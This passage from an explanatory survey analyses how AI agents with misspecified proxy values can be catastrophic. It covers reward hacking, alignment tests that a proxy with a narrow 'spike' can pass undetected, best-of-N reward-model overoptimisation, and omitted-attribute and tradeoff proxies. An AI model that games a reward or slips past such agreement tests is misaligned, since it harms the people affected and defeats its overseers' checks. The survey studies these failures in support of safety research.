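In March 2026 the same three researchers used a different pair of reference values, called primordial and contemporary. In the simplest case of their model, every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. The primordial value is the chance that a random attainable outcome is safe. The contemporary value is the chance of a safe outcome when an agent that knows nothing about human preferences randomly picks a way of acting. The researchers assume that the contemporary value is higher, which is plausible if the world is already in a good state and clumsy behaviour mostly leaves it unchanged.

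They placed the safety threshold between the two values and used it to prove that a safe proxy must contain a lot of information about human preferences. The primordial value roughly corresponds to what is now the orthogonal value, and the contemporary value to the baseline.

An early version of that paper defined the lower reference value, loosely, as what a maximally competent agent would achieve for people while pursuing a goal unrelated to their preferences. Marklund and colleagues expected such an agent to be catastrophic in many settings. They dropped the definition because it is valid only if this expectation is right, which depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. If competent agents with unrelated goals happened to leave people alone, the value meant to mark catastrophe would correspond to a harmless outcome. The definition of the orthogonal value involves no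 agent, so it doesn't assume that competent agents with unrelated goals reduce human value to that level, and this has to be proved separately.

They also decided against using an agent that acts at random. In Minecraft, such an agent would change almost nothing and score just below the baseline, but in a more fragile environment it might destroy everything.

### Reward hacking and existential catastrophe

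Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it without a threshold. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies, or ways of acting, in opposite orders. In one example, a robot cleans a house where a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner would prefer the kitchen, so the two reward functions are hackable. Yet a robot that maximises this proxy cleans all three rooms, which is what the owner wants.

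Hackability therefore isn't a sign of catastrophe, although in a finite world catastrophe does imply hackability. If g is η-catastrophic, every favourite state of the agent is worth at most η to humans, and some other state is worth more than η. Humans prefer that other state and the agent prefers its favourite, so g is a hackable proxy for human value if the agent has a policy leading to each. Hackability is also very common. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about cases where the available policies include every small variation on some policy. If neither the proxy nor the true reward is indifferent between all the available policies, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

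Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold to distinguish hacked results from mediocre ones. They take the threshold from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. A proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Average speed qualifies as a proxy for short commutes because the two usually go together among human drivers. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this condition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

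Whether the railway agent's values count as a proxy for human values depends on the base policy. If the base policy gives a collision a 1 per cent chance and the other three settings 33 per cent each, the correlation between the agent's values and human values is 0.89. If all four settings are equally likely, the correlation is −0.13, and the agent's values no longer count as a proxy in this sense. Marklund and colleagues also object that researchers can choose any base policy, including a very good one, so falling below it need not mean harm. Their other objection is that a single reference point gives no scale, so a policy slightly worse than the base counts the same as one far worse. Taking the absence of an agent as the base policy would address the objection about arbitrary choice but not the one about scale.

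The definition most similar to the degree formula comes from philosophy. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future. Leaving permanence aside, an event qualifies if it lowers expected value by more than α times as much as immediate, painless human extinction would, where α might be 90 per cent, though she also considers 50 per cent reasonable. This has the same form as the formula of Marklund and colleagues, with extinction in place of the orthogonal value and α in place of d.

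Greaves also gives a reason not to measure catastrophe by the best future that remains possible. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, but nearly all the expected value is gone. But under a definition based on expected value, whether something counts as a catastrophe depends on whose evidence we use to set the probabilities, and she does not claim that her preferred definition is the only reasonable one.

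Her benchmark identifies very bad events only if early extinction would itself be very bad, which some philosophers deny. She leaves open what those philosophers should use instead. The orthogonal value is one candidate, since its definition doesn't mention extinction, but using it would make the measure of catastrophe depend on the length of computer programs.

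## Can a test of agreement with human values exclude catastrophic agents?

One way to test an agent is to measure how often its values differ from human values and reject it if they differ too often. Cross and colleagues analyse an ideal version of this test, in which the developers know the exact rate of disagreement rather than estimating it from a sample. Even this version excludes catastrophic agents only under special conditions.

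### Finite worlds with no perfect state

Suppose the world has a finite number of states, |X|. Both f and g give every state a value between 0 (the worst imaginable outcome) and 1 (the best), though no actual state has to reach either end. The developers choose a disagreement rate β between 0 and 1, and an agent passes if the share of states at which g(x) ≠ f(x) is at most β. Every disagreement counts equally, whether the two values differ by 0.001 or by 1.

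Such a test can reject harmless agents. If g is half of f, the agent ranks everything as people do, but the two functions disagree about every state that isn't worth 0. Cross and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people and the agent use the same calibrated scale. Their theorems are about the opposite error, passing a fully catastrophic agent.

Theorem 4.1 covers worlds in which people assign no state a value of 1. In these worlds, if f is not constant, a fully catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β ≥ 1/|X|.

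To prove this, suppose first that β is below 1/|X|. Even a single disagreement is a share of 1/|X|, which exceeds β, so only f passes. An agent with human values is not catastrophic, because the states it most prefers are the best ones for humans.

Now suppose that β is at least 1/|X|. Let y be a state with the lowest human value, set g(y) = 1, and let g equal f everywhere else. Since g differs from f at only one state, it passes the test. Every other state has a g-value below 1, so y is the only state that maximises the agent's value. By the criterion for finite worlds, g is fully catastrophic.

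The railway agent is a four-state example of this construction. Each additional two-way switch doubles the number of states, so a single disagreement soon becomes a tiny share of the total.

| Switches | Settings | Share that one disagreement makes up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in a million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 in a trillion |

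With 20 switches, β has to be below 1/1,048,576, and then only f itself passes. Setting β at one in a million would still allow one disagreement. Developers could not realistically find that disagreement by sampling. If they checked 1,000 settings at random, they would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, and they would have to check nearly a million for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different model to reach a similar conclusion about how much developers would have to convey. It shows that a safe proxy must contain a lot of information about human preferences, measured in bits. The number of bits is a lower bound on the length of any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy, such as a compressed set of human choices. Unlike Theorem 4.1, this result concerns average performance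 over the preferences the designer might have, so it doesn't depend on one carefully chosen bad function.

For the junction with 20 switches, if each setting can have one of ten values, a complete description of f takes about 3.5 million bits in the worst case, where no setting's value gives any clue to another's. That is a small computer file, but people would have to judge every setting to produce it. Real preferences have patterns. "Avoid collisions" covers many settings at once, and a short description might cover nearly all of f, though that would not be enough under Theorem 4.1.

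### When some states are perfect

Theorem 4.2 allows people to value some states at 1. Let m be the number of these perfect states. If f takes at least three different values, a fully catastrophic proxy exists exactly when

β ≥ (m + 1)/|X|.

The proof begins with the perfect states, which people value at 1. A fully catastrophic agent cannot value anything above 1, so if it also valued a perfect state at 1, that state would be one of its favourites. But all its favourites have the lowest human value, so it must disagree with people about all m perfect states.

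Those m disagreements are not enough, and at least one more is necessary. Suppose g differs from f only at the perfect states. The agent's favourite states are worst states, where g equals f, so the highest value of g is the lowest value of f. Since g equals f at every other imperfect state too, f must also have its lowest value there. That leaves f with only two values, which contradicts the assumption of three.

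It is also sufficient. An agent can give 0 to every perfect state and 1 to one worst state, and agree with people about the rest. It then has m + 1 disagreements with people and values that worst state above every other state.

The condition about three values matters when people divide the world into perfect states and equally bad ones. If the bad states are worth 0.2, an agent can lower all the perfect states to 0, leave the bad ones alone, and so prefer the bad states with only m disagreements. If the bad states are worth 0, the same change produces only a tie, so the agent again needs one more disagreement. Cross and colleagues mention that the bound is lower for some two-valued functions, and those are the functions whose bad states are worth more than 0.

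Cross and colleagues consider Theorem 4.2 slightly more optimistic than Theorem 4.1. If a quarter of the settings at a junction with 20 switches were perfect, a fully catastrophic agent would have to disagree with people about at least 262,145 settings. A test with β at 25 per cent would therefore exclude every such agent, and a test that lenient might be feasible.

This protection is limited because it depends on the strict definition of catastrophe, which bans ties. An agent that raises one worst state to 1 and otherwise agrees with people disagrees with them about only one state. Like the tied railway agent, it is catastrophic only under the weaker definition, for which the bound is 1/|X| regardless of the number of perfect states.

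The protection also disappears if the test ignores small differences, as any practical test would. Suppose it ignores differences of up to α, such as 0.01. The agent can then value every perfect state at 0.995 and one worst state at 1, and the test will record a disagreement only on the worst state. That one disagreement is again enough for full catastrophe, this time under the strict definition. Neither of these two results appears in the paper by Cross and colleagues, but both follow directly from the criterion for finite worlds.

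### Partial catastrophes

Both finite theorems concern full catastrophe. Cross and colleagues do not work out the exact bound for a partial catastrophe, where η is above the lowest human value. The following derivation extends their argument and does not appear in their paper.

If there are no perfect states, the minimum is still one disagreement, so the bound stays at 1/|X| for every η.

If there are m perfect states, η is below 1 and no perfect state can be a favourite of the agent. As before, g must differ from f at all m of them. If these are the only disagreements, the agent's favourites are imperfect states that it values as people do, at η or less. Since it values nothing above its favourites, every other imperfect state is also worth at most η to humans. So m disagreements can be enough only if no state has a human value strictly between η and 1.

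If no state does, and at least one imperfect state is worth more than 0, then m disagreements are enough, because the agent can assign 0 to all the perfect states and pursue the best remaining state. The bound is m/|X| in this case and (m + 1)/|X| otherwise.

Suppose people value the four settings at the railway junction at 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. If η is below 0.7, an η-catastrophic agent must disagree with people about two settings, the same number as for a full catastrophe. If η is 0.7 or higher, disagreeing about one is enough, because the agent can undervalue the perfect setting and choose the one worth 0.7.

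A milder catastrophe therefore requires at most one fewer disagreement than the worst one, but there are more ways to produce it. With 20 switches and no perfect setting, there may be only one worst setting that an agent could overvalue to become fully catastrophic. If half of all settings are worth 0.5 or less, there are 524,288 settings that would make it 0.5-catastrophic in the same way. This affects how likely such an agent is, but not whether one can pass the test.

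### Continuous worlds

In a finite world, developers can in principle set β so low that only f passes, but in a continuous world they can't. Cross and colleagues take X to be the set of all lists of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. This range fixes their scale, since every non-constant continuous function on X has exactly one rescaled version with that minimum and maximum.

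The test now has a tolerance α as well as a disagreement rate β, both strictly between 0 and 1. The developers also choose a sampling distribution, which says how much weight each region of the world gets. An agent passes if

P(|g(x) − f(x)| > α) < β

for a state x drawn from this distribution. The distribution must have a density, which means that its probability is spread out and no single state has a positive share.

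Theorem 5.1 states that for every human value function f, every α and every β, a fully catastrophic proxy exists. The proof builds one by altering f.

1. Clamp f. Let λ be α/2 or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Raise all values below λ to λ and lower all values above 1 − λ to 1 − λ. No value changes by more than α/2, so the test registers no disagreement. The states that people consider perfect are now worth only 1 − λ to the agent.
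2. Add a spike. Choose a state b that is worth 0 to humans and give it a value of 1. Within a distance δ of b, let the value fall in a straight line from 1 at the centre to the clamped value at the edge.
3. Add a dip. Choose another state a and give it a value of 0, with values rising in a straight line to the clamped ones at distance δ. The dip is necessary only because clamping removed all the zeros, and a value function in this model must reach 0.
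4. Shrink δ until the agent passes. The spike and the dip are the only places where g can differ from f by more than α. As δ shrinks, the probability that the sampling distribution gives to these two regions tends to 0, so for a small enough δ it is below β.

The result is a continuous function that reaches 0 and 1, passes the test, and has b as its only maximum. We still need to show that optimising g destroys human value, whatever the optimiser.

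Take any small number ε. Because f is continuous and f(b) = 0, there is a ball around b in which every state has a human value below ε. Outside this ball, g stays at or below some number L that is less than 1. Let rₖ be the probability of ending up outside the ball at power k. By property 3 of optimisers, the probability that g is above L tends to 1, so rₖ tends to 0. Human value is below ε inside the ball and at most 1 outside it, so

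Eₖ[f] ≤ ε + rₖ,

and the right-hand side tends to ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, expected human value tends to 0.

Suppose, for example, that the state of the world is the share of a country's homes that have electricity, and that human value equals this share. With α at 0.1, β at 1 per cent and all shares equally likely in the sample, a δ of 0.003 is small enough. The agent agrees with people to within 0.05 almost everywhere, but it gives oddly low values to shares very close to one half, where the dip is, and it values a total blackout at 1. The table shows what the Boltzmann optimiser does with these values if all shares are equally likely at the start.

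| Optimisation power (k) | Probability that under 0.3% of homes have power | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.90 |
| 150 | 40% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 86% | 0.13 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

As its optimisation power increases, the agent at first supplies nearly everyone with electricity, but later causes a blackout. A test ten times as strict, with β at 0.1 per cent, would force the spike to be about ten times narrower. This would only raise the power at which a blackout becomes more likely than not from about 160 to about 210.

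The tolerance explains why Theorem 5.1 has no counterpart to the bound for perfect states. Clamping lowers all perfect states at once without using up any of the permitted disagreement. The agent then needs only one small region of real disagreement, which in a continuous world can be as small as the test requires.

### How strange is the spike?

The theorems do not give the probability that training would produce a catastrophic proxy. To estimate it, we would need to know how training selects among all the functions that pass the test. Cross and colleagues call the function with the spike "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strong. It is hard to think of a reason why an agent would place an extremely high value on a blackout but share human values about electricity at every other level of supply.

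The spike can be wide, however, and still have little probability. In one dimension, a region with little probability is a short interval. But in a world with 20 dimensions and uniform sampling, a ball that stretches almost from one side to the other has less than 3 parts in 100 million of the total volume. A spike that fills this ball rises gently over a long distance, yet a random sample would almost never include a state from it. Drawing the function on paper makes the spike look like a needle, so the error seems more contrived than it would have to be in a complicated world.

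The proof also depends on the density of the sampling distribution. If people have a single worst state b and the developers put the whole distribution on b, an agent that values b at 1 fails the test, so no fully catastrophic agent can pass. Cross and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weak, because η-catastrophic proxies still exist for every η above 0. Such an agent can put its spike right next to b, where human value is nearly 0.

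Any test that checks a finite list of states has the same weakness. An agent can agree with people about every state on the list and still have a spike between those states, at a state whose human value is as close to 0 as we like. Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply directly to such a list, because the list has no density.

### Testing the dangerous states more heavily

If an average hides rare disasters, developers could give the rare cases more weight. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a method of this kind. It starts from "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well a model's performance on sampled examples carries over to new examples from the same source. The theory's guarantees concern average error, which can be misleading. In the paper's self-driving example, model A predicts human driving slightly better than model B on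 wide, empty roads but responds worse to rare hazards. Because hazards are so rare, A has the better average, although it is catastrophically worse at what people want from a car.

Their solution is to replace the single average with several requirements, each with its own error measure, source of examples and pass mark. One requirement might be to imitate people in normal traffic, and another to avoid collisions in a set of hazardous situations. Once a model has met the first, further improvement on empty roads can't make up for failing the second.

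This would catch model A but does less against the spike. Suppose each requirement is a test of agreement between f and g with its own sampling density, tolerance and disagreement rate. The construction in the proof still works for any finite number of these tests, using the smallest tolerance and a δ small enough for every test. Putting more weight on hazards narrows the spike but doesn't remove it.

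In finite worlds the extra weight helps, and we can calculate how much. Suppose no state is perfect and the developers want to exclude every η-catastrophic agent. They have to give each state worth η or less a weight above β, since otherwise an agent could overvalue that state and still pass. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so if there are B such states, β has to be below 1/B. At the junction with 20 switches, if half the settings are that bad, the developers would need a β below 1 in 524,288 even if they ignored all the good settings. They would also need to know in advance which settings are bad, which is part of what the test was meant to establish. Concentrating weight on dangerous states works well when there are few of them and people can list them.

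Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also ask whether a model that meets the requirements used in training will meet new ones. They prove that developers can estimate the difference in how well it meets the two sets by testing it on a limited number of new requirements. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, their simplest method takes 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples. They are again estimating an average, this time over requirements. If one requirement in a thousand is to avoid a particular disaster, a model that fails it completely adds at most 0.001 to the average. They acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully represent what people want remains an open problem.

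### The same gap in learned rewards

Developers of language models face a practical version of this problem. In best-of-N, a model writes N responses to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the reward model's error as the average squared difference between its scores and the true quality of responses that the language model typically writes. Like β, this average gives little weight to rare cases.

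Suppose a reward model gives the top score of 1 to one worthless response in 10,000, and scores all other responses correctly and below 1. The reward model's average squared error is only 0.0001, but the worthless response wins whenever it is among the N candidates. The chance of this is 0.1 per cent when N is 10 and about 10 per cent when N is 1,000. When N is 100,000, it is almost certain. N corresponds to optimisation power, and the overrated response corresponds to the spike.

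Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical threshold. They also prove a limit that applies to every method of choosing a response, not just this one. It depends on coverage, a number C that is large when the language model rarely writes the good responses that one would like it to find. If the average squared error is ε², then for some true reward and some reward model with that error, the method falls short of those good responses by at least

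¼ · √(C · ε²).

With ε² = 0.0001 and C = 1,600, the shortfall is 0.1, ten times the typical error of the reward model. Like the theorems about catastrophic proxies, this is a worst-case result. At least one reward model with a small average error leads to a loss of this size, but most may not.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a more extreme case. There are infinitely many prompts, each with two possible responses, the first always good and the second always bad. The learner knows that the first is always good but has to learn about the second from examples. After any finite number of examples, some reward function fits them all but rates the second response as good on every unseen prompt. This function rates both responses equally on those prompts, so maximising it can produce the bad response on every one of them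 if the optimiser breaks ties the wrong way. A learner who always chose the first response would need no examples, so the failure comes from fitting a reward function and then maximising it.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues show that the problem isn't confined to worst cases. They used best-of-N with a publicly available reward model and several language models on a set of school mathematics problems. As N increased, accuracy first improved and then declined, while the reward model's scores stayed high. Wrong answers to arithmetic questions are far from catastrophic, but nobody had designed the reward model to contain a spike.

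## Is an agent safe if it values everything that humans value?

The agent that blacks out a country passes its alignment test because its values go wrong in a region too small for sampling to find. Requiring the agent always to prefer more homes with electricity to fewer would exclude it, because an agent with that preference can't value a blackout above everything else, however powerful it becomes. In a world with many goods, the corresponding test would require the agent to want more of each thing that people want more of. Whether that is enough depends on what happens when the goods compete.

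### Omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study agents that ignore some of these goods. In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, each of which measures something people care about. Human value, U, is a continuous function of the attributes that rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay fixed. Because resources are limited, a state is feasible only if a constraint function, C, is at most zero, and C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. The agent maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

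Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Human value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero, the best feed has 5 of each and is worth 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, which is worth 14.1. If the feed started with 2, 2, 6 and 6, in that order, it was worth 16, so the system made it worse, although human value may have risen along the way.

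The first theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a general reason why the omitted attributes end up at zero. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its lower bound, the agent could reduce it slightly without making the state any worse by its own values, and this would free some resources. The agent could then use those resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and reach a state it prefers, so the first state would not have been final.

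This doesn't yet show that people lose much. Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where human value is x + y and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each and is worth 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to its lower bound. If the bound is 0, happiness and human value are both 4.25. If the bound is −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, and human value drops to −5.68. With a bound of −100, human value drops to about −96. The agent keeps giving up beauty for ever smaller gains in happiness until it reaches the bound.

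The second theorem gives the condition under which this happens. For every u, the set of states that are feasible when the lower bounds are ignored, and worth at least u to people, must be compact, meaning it is closed and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, a big enough change to the world must be either infeasible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute, human value must end at or below u once that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

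Compactness leads to harm because it limits how high the proxy value can go in feasible states worth at least u to people. One of those states reaches this maximum. From there, the agent can lower an omitted attribute and raise one in the proxy, provided that the omitted attribute has room to fall. The new state's proxy value is above the maximum, so the state must be worth less than u to people. A powerful enough agent will exceed the maximum permanently.

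Diminishing returns make compactness likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra human value from increasing it slightly, per unit of resources used. If sensitivity never rises as an attribute increases, and tends to zero, the set is compact, given some further assumptions about how the attributes combine. All the harm comes from the omitted attributes. If the agent could hold them at their present levels, it could use human value with those levels fixed as its proxy, and any gain in the proxy would be an equal gain in human value. But it is hard to require an agent to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

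### Neth's objections

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the theorem covers only cases where the lower bounds are low enough. In the example with a bound of 0, a world that starts with 2 of each attribute rises in value from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off even though the agent has driven beauty to its minimum.

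This condition is too strong because it excludes every human value function that has a lower bound. For such a function, every feasible state is worth at least u when u is low enough, and the set of feasible states is unbounded. Yet rescaling human value to lie between 0 and 1, while keeping the order of the states, would not change the agent's behaviour, and people would still rank the outcome below the best state.

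He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are now. In the example, the condition holds for a world that starts with 3 of each, which is worth 6, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails for a world that starts with 2 of each. The condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so people who doubt that value comes in exact amounts can still accept it. Like the baseline value, it defines harm relative to the status quo.

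Neth also points out that the model covers only one type of proxy, which he calls a subset proxy. Someone who knows that x and y both matter, but not how much, might weight them equally and use x + y as the proxy. This proxy omits nothing, so the theorems don't apply to it.

### Tradeoff proxies

Cross and colleagues model this case by treating each attribute as a function that assigns a number to every world state, such as the amount of happiness or the number of cats. Human value is a continuous, strictly increasing function U of these numbers. An agent's value function is a tradeoff proxy if it is also a continuous, strictly increasing function, V, of the same attributes. The agent wants more of everything that people want more of and cares about nothing else, but it may weigh the attributes differently. For example, if the attributes are the well-being of different people, a tradeoff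 proxy includes everyone but may give some far more weight than others, whereas a subset proxy leaves some people out.

Strict increase is a strong assumption. It means that people never have enough of anything, which is doubtful for some attributes, such as the number of cats they own. Choosing a better attribute often avoids the problem. For example, value can keep increasing with the comfort of a room, but not with its temperature.

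One example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. The agent has accurate figures for both and wants both to be higher, yet it may still serve as many meals as possible regardless of whether anyone enjoys them.

Whether this can happen depends on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of feasible combinations in which no attribute can rise without another falling. It also includes combinations that states can approach as closely as we like but never reach exactly. By Theorem 6.1, if the feasible region is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a human value of at most η.

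The theorem requires only a bounded region, so it applies to human value functions that have a lowest value. Requiring compactness would exclude these functions. The lower bounds are part of the region's shape, so the theorem uses them unchanged.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose g is an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy. Since the region is bounded, V has its highest value at some point s* in the region or on its edge. This point is on the frontier, because V would be higher at any other point with at least as much of every attribute and more of one. Consider an optimiser that moves all the probability to a state with the attributes s* or, if no such state exists, along a series of states that approach s* and that the agent values more and more. This optimiser has the four required properties, and expected human value under it tends to U(s*). Since g is η-catastrophic under every optimiser,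 U(s*) is at most η.

The other direction requires a construction. Let s* be any frontier point worth at most η to people. We need an increasing function V that is higher at s* than anywhere else in the region. With two attributes, we can draw it:

1. Mark the quadrant of points that have at least as much of both attributes as s*. Because s* is on the frontier, it is the only point of the quadrant that belongs to the feasible region or its edge.
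2. Draw a curve through s* in the gap between the quadrant and the region. It comes down steeply just to the left of the quadrant, passes through s*, and continues to the right just below the quadrant, falling slightly all the way.
3. Let V(s) be the amount that we must subtract from both attributes of s to land on the curve. It is 0 on the curve, positive above it and negative below it.

The curve always falls, so any point on it with more of one attribute than another point has less of the other attribute. V is therefore strictly increasing. Every feasible point except s* lies below the curve, where V is negative, so s* is the only maximum. Much of the full proof is about keeping the curve inside the gap, which narrows to nothing at s*, without letting it rise anywhere.

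As with the spike, a powerful agent almost certainly ends up close to s*, so expected human value tends to U(s*), which is at most η.

### A worked example

Suppose a state has two non-negative attributes, a and b, and is feasible if a² + b² ≤ 1. The feasible region is a quarter of a disc, and the frontier is its curved edge. Human value is 2a + b, so the worst state is a = b = 0, which has value 0.

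| What the agent maximises | Where it ends (a, b) | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (human values) | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 |
| a + 2b | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.79 |
| a + 10b | (0.10, 0.995) | 1.19 |
| b + a³/4 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| b only (a subset proxy) | (0, 1) | 1 |

If the two weights are swapped, people lose about a fifth of what they could have had. An agent that maximises a weighted sum always keeps some *a* if its weight on *a* is above zero, because the edge is flat at (0, 1) and getting the first small amount of *a* means giving up almost no *b*.

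The agent that maximises b + a³/4 also wants more a in every situation, but when a is small, it values extra a too little to give up even the small amount of b required. On the curved edge, b is at most 1 − a²/2 and a³/4 is at most a²/4, so their sum is at most 1 − a²/4, which is highest when a is 0.

Human value can't fall below 1 here with a tradeoff proxy. On the curved edge, a and b lie between 0 and 1, so a + b is at least a² + b², which is 1, and human value is at least a + b. By Theorem 6.1, no tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic for any η below 1, so none is fully catastrophic. The disagreement tests for continuous worlds couldn't guarantee this, however strict the developers made them.

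In the last two rows of the table, the agent that wants both attributes ends in the same state as the agent that ignores one of them. This happens generally in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model when the feasible region is bounded, although neither paper mentions it. An agent with a subset proxy never leaves resources unspent, since it could always use them to raise an attribute it cares about. Its final state is therefore on the frontier, and the construction above produces a tradeoff proxy whose only maximum is that state. Requiring an agent to value everything doesn't improve the worst case in this model, because the agent may value some things only negligibly.

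### What sets the floor

Agents with tradeoff proxies achieve at least the lowest human value on the frontier. That minimum depends on how much the attributes compete. In the following regions, human value is again 2a + b, neither attribute can be negative, and the worst state has value 0.

| Feasible region | Best human value | Lowest value on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| a and b each at most 1 | 3 | 3 |
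| The same, with a + b at most 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| a² + b² ≤ 1 | 2.24 | 1 |
| a²/100 + b² ≤ 1 | 20.02 | 1 |

In the first region the attributes don't compete, so the frontier is a single point and every tradeoff proxy leads to the best state. Cross and colleagues call regions where partial catastrophe is impossible "sturdy" and consider them unnatural, presumably because real-world goods usually compete. In the last region, people could have up to 10 units of a, so an agent that neglects a wastes nearly everything.

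The number of attributes matters too. Suppose human value is the sum of the well-being of n people, and the squares of their well-being can add up to at most 1. The best outcome divides resources equally and is worth √n. The worst point on the frontier gives everything to one person and is worth 1. With 100 people, the worst point is worth 10 per cent of the best, and with 10,000 people it is worth 1 per cent. An agent that cares about everyone, but about one person far more than the rest, can bring this about.

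The floor also depends on whether one good can make up for another. In the myth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell retell, King Midas gets all the gold he wants and starves, since no amount of gold replaces food. To model this in the quarter disc, let human value be the smaller of a and b, plus one hundredth of their sum. The best state is worth 0.72, but (0, 1) is worth only 0.01. A floor still exists, but it is too low to be much comfort. This is closer to the fragility that Yudkowsky described, where losing one part of human value ruins the rest, except that here the agent values everything humans value.

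A poor outcome on the frontier may still be better than the present. If the quarter-disc world starts at (0.3, 0.3), it is worth 0.9 under the original human values, and optimising any tradeoff proxy eventually improves on that. If it starts at (0.7, 0.7), it is worth 2.1, and even the agent with swapped weights leaves people worse off, at 1.79. When an agent with a tradeoff proxy moves the world to a state it values more, at least one attribute must have risen. But people may value that attribute much less than the ones that fell, and developers would need to stop or correct the agent before it went too far.

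### When full catastrophe returns

With regions of a different shape, the floor can drop to the worst state. By Corollary 6.1, for a bounded region, there are human values and a tradeoff proxy that is fully catastrophic for them exactly when the region or its edge contains a point that can't be compared with any other. Every other point then has more of some attribute than this point and less of another.

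This is because full catastrophe requires a frontier point with the lowest human value. No other point in the region can have at least as much of every attribute, since this one is on the frontier. No other point can have at most as much of every attribute either, since people would value it less, and this point already has the lowest value. Conversely, if a point meets both conditions, the construction for Theorem 6.1 gives an agent that ranks it highest, and the mirror image of that construction gives human values that rank it lowest.

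Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a rhombus that slopes down from left to right. For example, its corners (a, b) could be (0, 3), (2, 2), (3, 0) and (1, 1).

| Corner (a, b) | Human value (a + 3b) | Agent's value (3a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 9 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 9 |

People and the agent both want more a and more b, and disagree only about the weights. Weighted sums have their highest and lowest values at corners, so the agent's best state is the worst one for people, and vice versa. This doesn't require a function as contrived as a³/4. A milder disagreement would do much less harm. If the agent maximised 3a + 2b, it would go to (2, 2), which is worth 8 to people.

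Cross and colleagues describe such regions as possible, "but not terribly natural". They don't explain this at length, but the rhombus is odd in that there is no way to reduce a at (3, 0) without gaining some b. In most situations it is easy to waste things. A restaurant can throw away food without making its customers any happier, and a government can burn money.

The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell has this feature. Cost increases with every attribute, so it is always feasible to lower an attribute that is above its lower bound, and doing so makes people worse off. The only state that can't be made worse this way is the one with every attribute at its lower bound. If any other state is feasible, the state with every attribute at its lower bound isn't on the frontier, because the other state has more of at least one attribute and no less of the rest. No tradeoff proxy is therefore ever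 fully catastrophic in that model. However, this rules out only the very worst outcome, and the floor may be barely above it.

### Valuing something extra

A tradeoff proxy depends only on human attributes. This restriction is easy to overlook, but the floor disappears without it. The following example is not in the paper by Cross and colleagues.

The quarter disc example can include a third quantity, c, that the agent likes and people don't care about. All three quantities compete for the same resources, so a² + b² + c² ≤ 1, and none can be negative. Human value is still 2a + b, and the best state is worth 2.24. An agent that maximises 2a + b + c weighs a and b exactly as people do, and it ends at a human value of 2.04. If its weight on c is 10, human value ends at 0.49, and with a weight of 100 it ends at 0.05. An agent that maximises c + (a³ + b³)/4 ends with only c, by the same reasoning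 as for b + a³/4. This agent is fully catastrophic, even though the region has an ordinary shape and the agent always wants more of both a and b.

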